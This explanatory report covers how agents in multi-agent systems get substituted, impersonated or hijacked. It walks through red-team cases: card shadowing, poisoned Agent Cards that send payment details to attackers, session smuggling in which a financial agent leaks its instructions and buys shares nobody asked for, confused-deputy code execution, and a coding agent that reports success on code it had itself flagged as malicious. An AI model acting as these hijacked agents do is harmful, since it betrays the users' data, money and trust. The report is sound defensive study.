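# Detecting when an agent in a multi-agent system has been swapped or hijacked

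## What does it mean for an agent to be swapped or hijacked?

An AI agent is a language model together with the instructions, tools, memory and credentials it uses to carry out a task. In a multi-agent system, an orchestrator, which may be another agent or an ordinary program, divides a task among several agents and collects their results. Some of those agents belong to other organisations. The orchestrator then has to be able to identify each agent it is dealing with until that agent's work comes back. An agent has been swapped, or substituted, if another program or model answers in its place, and hijacked if it keeps running but follows someone else's instructions.

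*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, counts each agent that can separately receive and send messages as a member of the system, even if the same model runs more than one of them. Agents pass authority to each other as well as information. An agent that accepts a task may also gain the right to open files, spend money or trigger the next step, so an orchestrator that mistakes one agent for another may give that right to the wrong agent.

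### A supplier check

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for handing work between agents. Google released it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation now houses the project. According to the foundation's guide, *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 dates from March 2026 and more than 150 organisations support the standard. A client agent sends requests on a user's behalf, and a remote agent processes them and returns results (A2A Project). In a Google tutorial, readers build a purchasing concierge that deals with two remote sellers, one for burgers and one for pizza.

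Suppose a manufacturer wants to buy valves from a supplier it has never used. Its purchasing orchestrator must check the supplier before paying a deposit, and it gives that job to a remote agent run by a credit-reference company. The orchestrator first fetches the remote agent's Agent Card, a file at a fixed place on the company's website that lists the agent's name, skills, address and login requirements. It then sends the task. The remote agent looks up the supplier in the company register and reads its accounts and website, while the orchestrator receives status updates such as "working" and "completed". Finally, the remote agent sends a one-page report that the supplier is sound, and the orchestrator pays the deposit.

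The client has seen almost nothing of how the report was produced. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, and according to Ghumare, the client does not get the agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. Companies have good reason to want this opacity. *Seven Security Challenges That Must be Solved in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes rival firms whose agents plan deliveries together while each firm keeps its data and policies private. The paper also points out that such firms often have no common authority to vouch for both sides, which gives impostors an opportunity.

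### Four ways the report can be false

Suppose the supplier is in fact insolvent. The orchestrator has received a tidy report from the right address, but any of four different things may have happened.

Someone may have redirected the traffic so that another program answered at the agent's address and the credit company's agent never received the task. An orchestrator that checks only the address will not detect this. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports that current frameworks are little better, because they recognise an agent by its position in the workflow and require no credential (a key, token or certificate that shows who an agent is). A survey, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), describes systems that rely on role descriptions in the conversation, which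 an attacker can imitate if they can insert messages.

Impersonation is a kind of substitution in which the new agent claims the expected agent's name or uses its credentials, such as a stolen copy of its key. If the orchestrator identifies the genuine agent only by its key, it cannot tell the two apart.

The address and key may also be correct and still under the credit company's control, while the model or the instructions behind them have changed. The company may have moved to a cheaper model. An employee may have rewritten the instructions so that certain suppliers always pass. If the company buys its model through a relay, a service that passes requests to a model run by someone else, the relay may have made the change without telling anyone. An attacker may also plan the change from the start. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes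 an attacker who begins by supplying a useful, harmless agent and wins approval for it. An inspection before approval cannot rule this out, so the paper recommends constant monitoring while the system runs. Such changes are hard to police because most of them are innocent. Companies update their models and instructions all the time, so correctly detecting a change is not enough to establish wrongdoing.

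Finally, the agent may not have changed. The credit company's own agent, with its usual model and instructions, read the supplier's website. The site contained a request for visiting agents to give a favourable report, and the agent complied.

These failures require attackers with different kinds of access. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control only outside content or services, authorised users, attackers who control one or more of the participating agents, and attackers who control shared machinery such as the router. The supplier with the doctored website belongs to the first group, because it needed no access to either company's systems and only had to know that an agent would read the site. Redirecting the orchestrator's traffic requires control of the shared machinery, and rewriting the agent's instructions requires control of the agent itself.

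### Hashes and signatures

Most proofs of identity rely on two tools from cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The US standards institute NIST requires that nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, or construct a file to match a hash chosen beforehand. The hash can therefore be used to identify the file. If the manufacturer approves the remote agent's instructions in March and records their hash, it can compare hashes in June and detect even a single altered comma. The comparison doesn't show whether a change is an improvement or sabotage. It also doesn't show that the remote agent actually uses the file that was hashed, so the manufacturer has to trust whoever computed the hash.

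A public-key signature uses a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner publishes. Software combines the private key with a hash of the message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, this provides assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that it has not changed since. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, so the signer cannot easily disown it later. To prove that it is present at a given moment, an agent can sign a random number that the orchestrator has just chosen, which prevents an impostor from replaying an old signature.

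In practice, "the claimed signer" means whoever holds the private key. A signature doesn't show whether the message is true. The false report on the valve supplier would have a valid signature if a thief had the key, the company had changed its model, or the website had misled the agent.

The claim that nobody can forge a signature may also stop being true. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported no immediate threat to the public and did not disclose their methods or name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised after a briefing that people assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Most signatures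 now in use belong to those two families. The findings do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which include two signature standards approved in August 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027. A forged signature would have the same effect on an orchestrator as a stolen key, because the check would pass even though the orchestrator was communicating with the wrong party.

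### Prompt injection

The doctored website is a case of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Bappy and colleagues explain why this works by dividing the tokens (small units of text) that a model processes into two sets, the operator's instructions and the material the agent has retrieved. A safe design would keep the two sets apart. In practice the model receives both as one context, and nothing in the format marks which tokens are instructions and which are only material to work on. The credit company's "assess this supplier" and the supplier's "report favourably" arrive by the same channel, so the model has to infer from the wording and context which to follow.

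Models differ in how well they resist hijacking, and none resists it perfectly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped to analyse a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. With that many attempts, a single success is easy to achieve and doesn't show how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. The differences between models are more informative. Attack success rates varied sharply, and more capable models were not always safer.

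The attack can spread beyond the agent that read the website, because the orchestrator will read that agent's report. Ko and colleagues describe how a compromised agent can pass hostile instructions to its partners in this way, so the manufacturer's orchestrator might be hijacked next.

### Which check could notice which failure

Four kinds of check are available. A credential check requires the agent to prove that it holds the expected key. Attestation is signed evidence of what software, model or settings a machine is running, and it often relies on special hardware. A fingerprint is a statistical pattern in a model's outputs or actions that identifies the model. Testers usually look for it by comparing suspect answers with a reference, which is a set of answers known to come from the genuine model. A behaviour monitor tracks the agent's actions and raises an alarm when they do not fit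 the task. The table shows what each check could detect if it worked as intended.

| What went wrong | Credential check | Attestation | Fingerprint | Behaviour monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another program answers at the agent's address | Yes | Yes | If it runs a different model | If it acts differently |
| A thief uses the agent's key | No | Yes, unless the thief can also produce the evidence | If the thief runs a different model | If the thief's program acts differently |
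| Same address and key, different model or instructions | No | Yes, if the evidence covers whatever changed | Yes for the model, less surely for the instructions | If the change affects its actions |
| Same agent, hostile instructions picked up mid-task | No | No | Unlikely, since the model is the same | Yes, if the instructions change what it visibly does |

Credentials are the weakest check in the table, although a login is the only one of these checks that has a standard place in an Agent Card. Attestation covers more cases, but it doesn't detect the doctored website attack, because the machine is still running the correct software. The behaviour monitor is therefore almost the only check that works for the bottom row.

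How much a monitor can do there depends on who runs it. Yang and colleagues write that a defence cannot reliably detect a failure that happens outside its view, and A2A's opacity hides most of the supplier check from the manufacturer. The credit company could see its agent open the accounts, find the losses, visit the website and then write a glowing report, but the manufacturer sees only the report. It could judge whether the text looks odd, or pay a second agency to repeat the work, but the conclusive evidence is on someone else's servers.

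### Why a good monitor can be mostly wrong

Two numbers describe how well such a test performs. The detection rate is the share of real substitutions or hijackings that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that it flags. For example, a monitor with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags, on average, 95 of every 100 real cases and 1 of every 100 honest ones.

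Suppose the credit company's agent handles 10,000 sessions and attackers hijack 10 of them. The monitor catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest sessions, which is about 100. Staff therefore receive about 110 alarms, of which fewer than one in ten is real. In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

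share of alarms that are real = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Lowering the false-alarm rate would do far more to make alarms reliable than catching more hijackings would. A monitor that caught all ten hijackings would still be wrong in about 100 of its 110 alarms. If its false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, roughly half its alarms would be real.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper's example is a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector caught every trace, its false-alarm rate would have to be as low as one in 100,000 records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected the person on duty to start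 ignoring alarms long before they became that unreliable, and noted that people in the trade recommend defeating burglar alarms in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards careless. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the fallacy persisted and that the field had no clear understanding of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

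The difficulty affects the four checks unequally. An honest agent with the right key practically never fails a signature check by chance, because verification is exact arithmetic. Fingerprints and behaviour monitors give probabilistic results, so they are usable only if their false-alarm rates are low enough.

The number of false alarms also depends on the unit being judged. Axelsson counted log records, while the example above counts whole sessions. If the same monitor judged each step of a 20-step session separately, with a 1% false-alarm rate per step and independent errors, about 18% of honest sessions would set off at least one alarm. The monitor would then falsely flag about 1,800 of the 10,000 sessions instead of 100.

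## How can another program take an agent's place?

A program can take an agent's place without disguising itself if the pipeline recognises agents only by their position in the workflow. This weakness matters most after a failed call. Suppose the credit-reference company's remote agent is itself a small pipeline, in which one agent searches the company register. A search times out, and the orchestrator sends the request again. If a different program is now listening at that position and replies in the expected format, the orchestrator treats the reply as the register agent's and passes it on.

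Bappy and colleagues write the missing safeguard as a rule. Let *a* be the agent the orchestrator wants and *p* the program that answers. The orchestrator should accept

*p* as *a* if and only if verify(*p*, *a*) = 1

where "verify" is a cryptographic check of a credential that belongs to *a*.

An attacker can put another program in an agent's place by redirecting the traffic meant for that agent. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), an early threat analysis, describes an attacker sending a client's requests to a fake server by tampering with the domain name system, which turns web names into network addresses.

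### Unchecked retries in ordinary runs

To see how often real systems allow this substitution, Bappy and colleagues examined 147 recorded runs from TRAIL, a public collection in which people had labelled 836 errors. They kept a type of error only if an attacker could trigger it deliberately, it recurred at the same point in several runs, and it damaged later steps. The substitution weakness met all three conditions and appeared in 77 of the 147 runs. In 45 runs, agents repeated tool calls after an error without any check that the retry reached the same endpoint, the address where a program receives requests.

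Nobody attacked the systems in these runs, so the runs show only where an impostor could have taken an agent's place. The lack of attacks also explains why all 147 runs had a perfect security score in TRAIL. An operator therefore couldn't use that score to judge whether the system checks identities.

Of the 77 runs with the weakness, only 51 are evidence about one agent standing in for another. Those 51 were 44.0% of the runs from GAIA, a set of general questions for AI assistants, where one agent passed work to another. The other 26 were 83.9% of the runs from SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks, where a single agent worked alone and called tools. In those 26, a retry could have reached a different tool, but there was no second agent to replace. The same identity check would help in both situations.

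### Impostors in a ten-agent pipeline

Bappy and colleagues then attacked a pipeline of their own. An orchestrator routed each task and a planner divided it. An analyst, a coder and two research agents did the work, a reviewer and a critic checked it, and a summariser and a validator prepared the final answer. The team ran the whole pipeline on GPT-5-mini, then Claude Sonnet 4.5, then Kimi K2.5, and changed nothing else. For the substitution attack, they replaced genuine agents with impostors. The harshest version replaced two of three agents that worked in parallel. They counted an attack as successful if later agents accepted the impostor's false content and passed it on.

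Substitution succeeded at a rate of 0.76 to 0.78, depending on the model. The pipeline seldom corrected itself after a successful attack, and its best recovery rate was 0.22, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its accuracy was 0.80 without an attack and fell less under substitution than under the other attacks. Bappy and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the reviewing agents filtering out some of the false content.

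These rates measure how far false content spreads through a pipeline that requires no credentials. The impostor is already in place when each test starts, so the rates don't measure how hard it is to replace an agent.

The number of runs behind these results is also unclear. The paper describes 20 tasks, three versions of each attack, four kinds of attack and three models, which makes 720 attack runs, but it reports 1,080. Thirty tasks would produce 1,080 and would also fit the 90 attack-free runs it reports. Each model faced 60 substitution attempts if there were 20 tasks, or 90 if there were 30.

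### Does the architecture matter more than the model?

Bappy and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes from the pipeline's architecture and hardly at all from the model. If they are right, a company cannot keep impostors out by buying a better model.

For substitution, the measurements agree with them, since the three models' rates differ by only 0.02. With 60 or 90 attempts per model, that gap is one or two runs. Chance alone would typically move each rate by 0.04 or 0.05, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between models.

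The paper's broader comparison is weaker. It reports that success rates differ by at most 0.07 between models and by 0.25 between kinds of attack. However, its own success rates for prompt injection range from 0.61 to 0.72 across the models, a spread of 0.11. The gap of 0.25 is between the lowest of those rates and 0.86, the highest rate for an attack that makes the pipeline treat its task as already finished. The paper says this gap holds for any single model, which cannot be true because the gap is at most 0.14 for the model at 0.72.

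A more basic problem is that every run used the same pipeline, so the experiment varied the model and the attack but not the architecture. Adding a credential check to the pipeline and rerunning the same attacks on the same models would test the claim directly.

The paper also offers a formal argument. It defines the probability that attack *k* succeeds as

S(G, M, *k*) = Pr[B*ₖ*(*m*, *e*) = 0]

Here G is the pipeline, M the model, *m* a message and *e* the link between two agents that carries it. B*ₖ* equals 1 if the message satisfies the security condition that attack *k* violates, and 0 if it doesn't. M appears only on the left of the equation, and Bappy and colleagues infer that changing the model leaves the success rate unchanged. But the equation cannot show that the model is irrelevant, because it was written without the model on the right. Models write the messages, and some might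 refuse to pass on a strange answer, which would count as a failed attack in the paper's experiment. A narrower version of the argument does hold, because no model, however capable, can check a credential that the pipeline never requests.

### Copied Agent Cards

An orchestrator that uses A2A doesn't rely only on an agent's position to identify it, because it reads an Agent Card before sending any work, but an attacker can copy the card too. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, a Palo Alto Networks analysis by Fu, Chen and colleagues, describes "agent card shadowing", in which an attacker clones a trusted agent's card and changes details such as the address for tasks. If a manufacturer that uses a credit company's agent to check suppliers picked up the cloned card, it would see the credit company's name and skills but send its checks to the attacker. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging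 A2A Protocol* describes a version in which the attacker publishes the forged card on a domain whose name closely resembles the real one, without having to break into the credit company.

How the manufacturer looks for agents determines whether it ever finds the copy. A2A does not prescribe a method. According to *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026), an orchestrator may get card addresses from its own configuration, a curated registry, or the standard location on a company's website. If the manufacturer's staff entered the credit company's address in the configuration, the orchestrator would never find a copy on another domain. An orchestrator that searches a registry might find both the original and the copy.

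*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested that second situation. It showed five models one genuine card among about ten near-copies, each differing in a single detail, such as one character of the name, the address or the version number. On average, the models chose a copy about 82% of the time.

That sounds as if the forgeries were persuasive, but a blind guess among so many cards would have failed about 90% of the time. The models did slightly better than guessing. The researchers also varied the number of copies:

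| Copies beside the genuine card | Measured failure rate | Failure rate of a blind guess |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

Most of the rise comes from adding more wrong answers. The models had almost no way to tell the cards apart, and in some cases no reader could. Someone who sees versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.1 of the same card cannot tell from the text which one the publisher issued. The Agentic AI Foundation's guide calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion." Identifying the real card takes outside evidence, such as an address the company gave in a contract, an earlier copy of the card, or the publisher's digital signature.

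Keeping an earlier copy of an agent's card helps only if the orchestrator compares it with the current one. Fu and colleagues explain that A2A clients detect changes by fetching the card again and noticing a new version number. The publisher has to raise that number, and the software kit that Fu and colleagues examined neither compares versions nor issues a warning. An attacker who takes over the genuine website could therefore change the address on the card and leave the version number alone. Comparing hashes of the whole card would reveal the edit. Clients that are slow to refresh may also keep using a malicious card after the publisher has corrected it.

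SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* adds that an attacker who can redirect the card's own address can serve a version with weaker login requirements. The client would then follow the card's rules and still send its task to the wrong party.

### A card that wins every task

An attacker can also take over an agent's work without copying anything. Orchestrators often choose between agents by having a language model read all the cards. Fu and colleagues show that in Google's sample code, the host program fetches the card of every agent on its list and puts the descriptions into the model's instructions. Whoever supplies an agent writes its description, so an attacker can write one that makes the model more likely to choose their agent.

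*Agent In the Middle*, from the security firm LevelBlue, describes a demonstration by the firm's SpiderLabs team in which a rogue agent took a task suited to another agent. SecureW2 dates the demonstration to 2025. A consultant set up a host and four dummy agents on one machine. One repeated text, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth was a rogue whose card described it as good at everything and included a request that the host choose it every time. When the consultant asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host's model chose the rogue, even though the model's written reasoning identified the currency agent as directly relevant.

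From there the rogue agent would receive whatever data users sent with their tasks. It could return an error, or a slightly wrong exchange rate that nobody questioned. A credential check would not have stopped it, because the agent used its own name and could have presented its own valid key.

The demonstration covers only one question, and the attacker must already have compromised an agent on the host's list or added a new one. The card both overstated the agent's skills and included an instruction to the model, which is a form of prompt injection, and one question is not enough to separate the effects of these two techniques.

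Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, come closer to isolating the effect of advertising. They duplicated the card of a flight-booking agent, altered its wording, and had two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose an agent for 106 booking requests. When one description was the other repeated three times, the models chose the longer one 89.6% of the time on average. They chose a positively worded description over a negative one about 98% of the time. Few companies advertise their agents in negative terms, but even when the two descriptions were close in tone, the models chose the more positive one 84% of the time. An attacker could therefore attract work with ordinary praise, which a filter for suspicious commands would not catch.

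### Boastful cards in public use

At least one such card is in circulation. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two people labelled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein and stated, in the middle of its marketing text, that Einstein should be the top recommendation. The survey does not show whether any orchestrator followed this advice. It also provides little evidence about copied cards, because the labellers judged only the text, and a faithful copy of an honest card would have looked benign.

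The same researchers tested whether a separate language model could screen cards before an orchestrator read them. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards, but also 14 of the 282 benign ones, so 64% of its alarms were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28, but also 129 benign cards, so only 18% of its alarms were correct.

The choice of model mattered even more for subtle boasting. The researchers took 60 benign cards from the survey and added text designed to improve each agent's ranking. GPT-5.5 detected all 60, while Phi-4, a small open model, detected 17%.

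Screening can flag suspicious wording, but it cannot confirm that a plausible description is true. *A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the publisher supplies every field in A2A's description of a skill and that the protocol cannot verify any of them. Even a signed card proves only who published it. A dishonest agent can advertise a sensitive service, accept confidential data and return invented results without breaking the protocol's rules. Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties sign statements about an agent's skills, and that clients require such a statement before they send the agent sensitive work. They acknowledge that this would not guarantee what the agent does once it is running.

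Li and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind by placing one agent with a harmless-looking card in each of three systems, for travel, healthcare and finance, and having it return fabricated data. None of the systems detected this, even though the agent's instructions required it to label its answers as fabricated. The healthcare system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595, and the other two systems' scores fell by between 0.17 and 0.21.

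### The Moltbook exposure

An attacker who obtains an agent's credential can take its place without copying its card or writing a flattering one. In early 2026 this became possible for every account on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and exchange private messages. The fullest description is *Hacking Moltbook* by Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers found the problem within minutes of starting to browse the site.

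Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a hosted database service. Its web pages contained a Supabase access key that any visitor could see. Showing this key is normal and safe if the site's owner also sets rules about which rows of the database each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set these rules, so the key gave any visitor access to the whole database.

Wiz could read about 1.5 million agent tokens, 35,000 email addresses and the private messages from 4,060 conversations. In some of those messages, agents had shared keys for other services, including OpenAI. Anyone who copied these keys could have used them outside Moltbook. Wiz could also change data, and confirmed this by editing a live post.

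The tokens made impersonation possible. A token is a secret string that an agent sends with each request, and the site uses it to decide which account is acting. Moltbook had no other way to tell who was behind an account, so anyone with a copied token could post and send messages as that agent and benefit from its reputation. Because the database held every agent's token, one mistake exposed them all.

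Even when no one had stolen a Moltbook account, its name was little evidence of who was using it. The 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. Moltbook did not check whether an AI was involved, so people could post as "agents" by sending an ordinary web request.

Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the fault 18 minutes later. By 23:29 the maintainer had closed the table that held the tokens. Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts, and the maintainer blocked that at 00:44 on 1 February. After Wiz discovered more exposed tables, the maintainer made the last fix at 01:00, just over three hours after first contact. However, closing a table does not cancel tokens already copied from it, and Wiz's timeline does not show whether or when Moltbook replaced them.

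The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly independently discovered the opening, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of Moltbook's agents. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media confirmed that the keys were accessible and demonstrated a takeover with O'Reilly's permission. Moltbook did not immediately respond to *Fortune*'s request for comment (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*).

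Wiz reports no malicious use of the tokens, but it doesn't describe looking for any. It says the exposure raises questions about the integrity of all posts, votes and reputation scores from that period. The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because a post made with a stolen token would appear under the real agent's name and look like any other.

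## How can a genuine agent be turned in the middle of a task?

An attacker who hijacks an agent can act under its name without stealing its token, because the agent keeps using the token on the attacker's behalf. In a typical agent, the model writes the next action, and ordinary software around the model carries it out and adds the agent's key or token to each outgoing request. Hijacking changes what the model writes, but the software still attaches the genuine key or token to the hostile requests, so credential checks pass throughout the attack.

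*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) compares agents with computer operating systems and treats prompt injection as an old kind of attack that agents don't block. A protected operating system never lets outside data set the rules for which program runs next. Messages between agents are open to the same attack because the label naming the sender is just more text.

*AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) describes an attack on Amazon's service for running agents in which a single malicious prompt could let an attacker steal credentials and compromise other agents in the same account and region. With those credentials, the attacker could also impersonate an agent.

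### Agent session smuggling

A hostile agent can react to its target over the course of a conversation, while a hostile web page can't and so has only one chance to work. In October 2025 Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, described an attack that exploits this and called it agent session smuggling. In this attack, a remote agent attacks the client agent that gave it work.

The client sends the remote agent an ordinary request. The remote agent starts on it, but before it answers, it sends the client further messages that look like part of the job, and the client replies to them or acts on them. The remote agent then returns the result the client asked for, so the user sees a normal answer.

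An honest agent may also need to ask for a missing detail in the middle of a task, so a message that does this is not suspicious in itself. A2A supports such exchanges by being stateful, meaning that agents keep earlier messages and use them to interpret new ones. Anything the client has already disclosed or agreed to becomes part of the context for its next reply. The attacker can therefore open with a harmless question, read the answer and choose the next message based on it.

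Unit 42 contrasts this with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server usually handles each call separately and has no model of its own, so a malicious one has less opportunity to adapt. Unit 42 also cites research in which defences worked less well against attacks spread over several turns. Its example, by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, is about people trying to talk a model out of its safety rules, so it is only indirect evidence about one agent misleading another.

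Unit 42 built two demonstrations with the same pair of agents. A financial assistant managed a user's investments and could buy shares. It got market news from a malicious research assistant.

In the first demonstration, the user asked for their portfolio and profile and then for a briefing on the AI market. The financial assistant passed the request for news to the research assistant, which replied with a series of clarifying questions. The financial assistant answered them, gradually disclosing its instructions, its tools, the format for calling each tool, and the whole history of its session with the user. Its log has 17 entries between the request for news and the final briefing. Unit 42 could see them because it used a developer's interface that displays every internal step. A customer using an ordinary chat window would probably have seen only the briefing.

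The second demonstration began with another request for news. This time the research assistant sent extra "processing requirements", and the financial assistant responded by buying 10 shares the user had not asked for. The log contains only four entries between the request and the reply. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the share-buying tool, either from public information or from an attack like the first one.

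These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate. It had not seen the attack in the wild, and it found no flaw in A2A itself. The weakness comes from the client's trust in its partner, so any protocol that lets agents remember a conversation could be exposed in the same way. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. The supplier check is riskier because a manufacturer controls the orchestrator and a credit company controls the agent it hires.

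### Defences against a hostile partner

Unit 42 recommends four defences but reports no tests of them. It considers human approval the most effective. When the client is about to take a sensitive action, the software around the model should pause and ask the user through a channel that the model cannot influence, such as a push notification or a fixed part of the app. A hijacked model that wrote the question itself could describe the action as harmless.

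Such a prompt would probably have stopped the purchase of shares. It would have stopped the leak only if the company also treated answering a partner's questions as a sensitive action. But users who had to approve every answer would soon approve them without reading them.

In the second defence, the client records the purpose of the user's request when the session starts, checks whether each later instruction fits that purpose, and ends the session if one strays too far. An order to buy shares clearly departs from a request for news. The clarifying questions in the first demonstration would be harder to catch, because each one looked harmless. This defence is a behaviour monitor, so its value depends on how often it also ends honest sessions.

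Unit 42 also recommends checking signed Agent Cards before a session starts. This would keep out an impostor, but Unit 42 acknowledges that it doesn't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent. The research assistant could have had a valid signature in both demonstrations. The signed record would still help an investigator work out afterwards which agent sent the instructions.

The last recommendation is to show users what their agent is doing, including its tool calls and any instructions it receives from other agents. That would have made the share purchase visible, though possibly only after the order had gone through.

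### Poisoned Agent Cards

An orchestrator can pick up hostile instructions from an Agent Card before the user gives it a task. A card that exaggerates an agent's abilities influences which agent gets the work, while a poisoned card contains instructions that change what the orchestrator does with the user's data.

Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026, demonstrates such an attack with a simulated hotel booking. The host agent, which acted as orchestrator, could fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, run Python code and delegate tasks. It collected and stored remote agents' cards in advance. One card, from an agent that offered hotel bookings, had malicious instructions in its description.

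Later, a user submitted a name, a destination, dates and payment card details. The host put the booking, all the stored agent cards and a list of its own tools into one prompt and asked its model for a plan. Under that plan, the host would first send the full booking, including the payment details, to an address the attacker controlled, and then delegate the booking to the hotel agent as usual. The host's software carried out the plan because both steps used approved tools in the correct format.

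Keysight, which sells network-testing software that now includes simulations of the attack, reports neither the number of runs nor a success rate. Its study shows that the attack can work, but not how often a current model would follow such a card. A 2025 conference talk, *One Agent to Rule Them All*, had already warned that copying text from an outside agent's card into an orchestrator's instructions gives attackers a way in.

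In Keysight's scenario, the poisoned card belonged to the hotel agent, which was going to receive the booking anyway. More worryingly, the host gave its model every stored card, so a poisoned card could affect a booking meant for a different, honest agent. A rule in the host's software limiting where it could send payment details would block the extra transmission even if the model had followed the card's instructions.

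Checking who published the card is less reliable, because an attacker may break into a legitimate company's website and poison its card there. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that the attacker then benefits from any trust the company has earned, including a place on an approved list. When they added explicit instructions to 60 genuine cards, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 detected all 60, while the weakest of nine screening models, Mistral Nemo, detected 52%. They did not test whether the altered cards would have hijacked an orchestrator.

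### Hijacked orchestration

Both attacks build on *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, early 2025), which showed how a web page could take control of a whole group of agents. The page contained a fake error message. The agent that opened the page passed the error on as a status report. The orchestrator, which is supposed to work around errors, then directed another agent to run the attacker's program.

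This is an old problem in computer security called the confused deputy, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The attacker had no access to the agent that could run code, and the agent that read the page could not run the program itself. But the orchestrator trusted the reading agent's reports and could give orders to the agent that ran code.

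Triedman and colleagues attacked three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models. In the main web-page test, they report average success rates of 45% to 64%, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. A plain average of their per-model rates gives about 49% to 77%. Individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. All four models are now well out of date, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

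Some of the failures came from the way the agents worked together. In one run, a coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it. In other runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. Anyone testing the coding agent alone would have counted its refusal in the first run as a success.

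Triedman and colleagues regard this as a different attack from prompt injection, because three earlier injection templates almost never worked on the same systems. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations the security firm released in July 2025, treats it as a variant of prompt injection. The second view fits the evidence better, because the comparison shows only that those three templates failed, and the fake error message is also an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads.

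Trail of Bits added a demonstration in which the hijacking outlasted the original task. A web-browsing agent could save the user's preferences for later. It visited a page that contained a false preference about how to handle any code the agent found, and saved that preference. When the user later sent the agent to a different page, the saved preference made it pass the code there to another agent, which ran it. The second page didn't have to persuade the agent to do this, and someone who investigated only the second task would have missed the cause.

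In another demonstration, Trail of Bits got past a browsing agent's security check, which used a model to inspect text from the web. The check did not cover the web address that the user supplied, so the firm put the hostile text there. The firm concludes that designers should build checks into the software that coordinates the agents rather than rely on any one agent to enforce them. It also recommends limiting what an agent can remember. A weather agent, for example, might be allowed to store only "Fahrenheit" or "Celsius" as the user's preferred unit.

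Later measurements suggest that messages between agents remain a useful route for attackers, although not the easiest one. Filters on incoming material never inspect these messages. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 48% for attacks through poisoned documents and 31% for attacks through messages between agents. Attacks that cascaded through the system succeeded least often, at 28%, but did the most damage when they worked.

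### Instructions that spread

A hijacked agent can also pass the hostile instructions to the agents it works with, which then hijack others. Triedman and colleagues summarise an early example by Lee and Tiwari (2024), in which self-copying prompts led groups of GPT-4o agents to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

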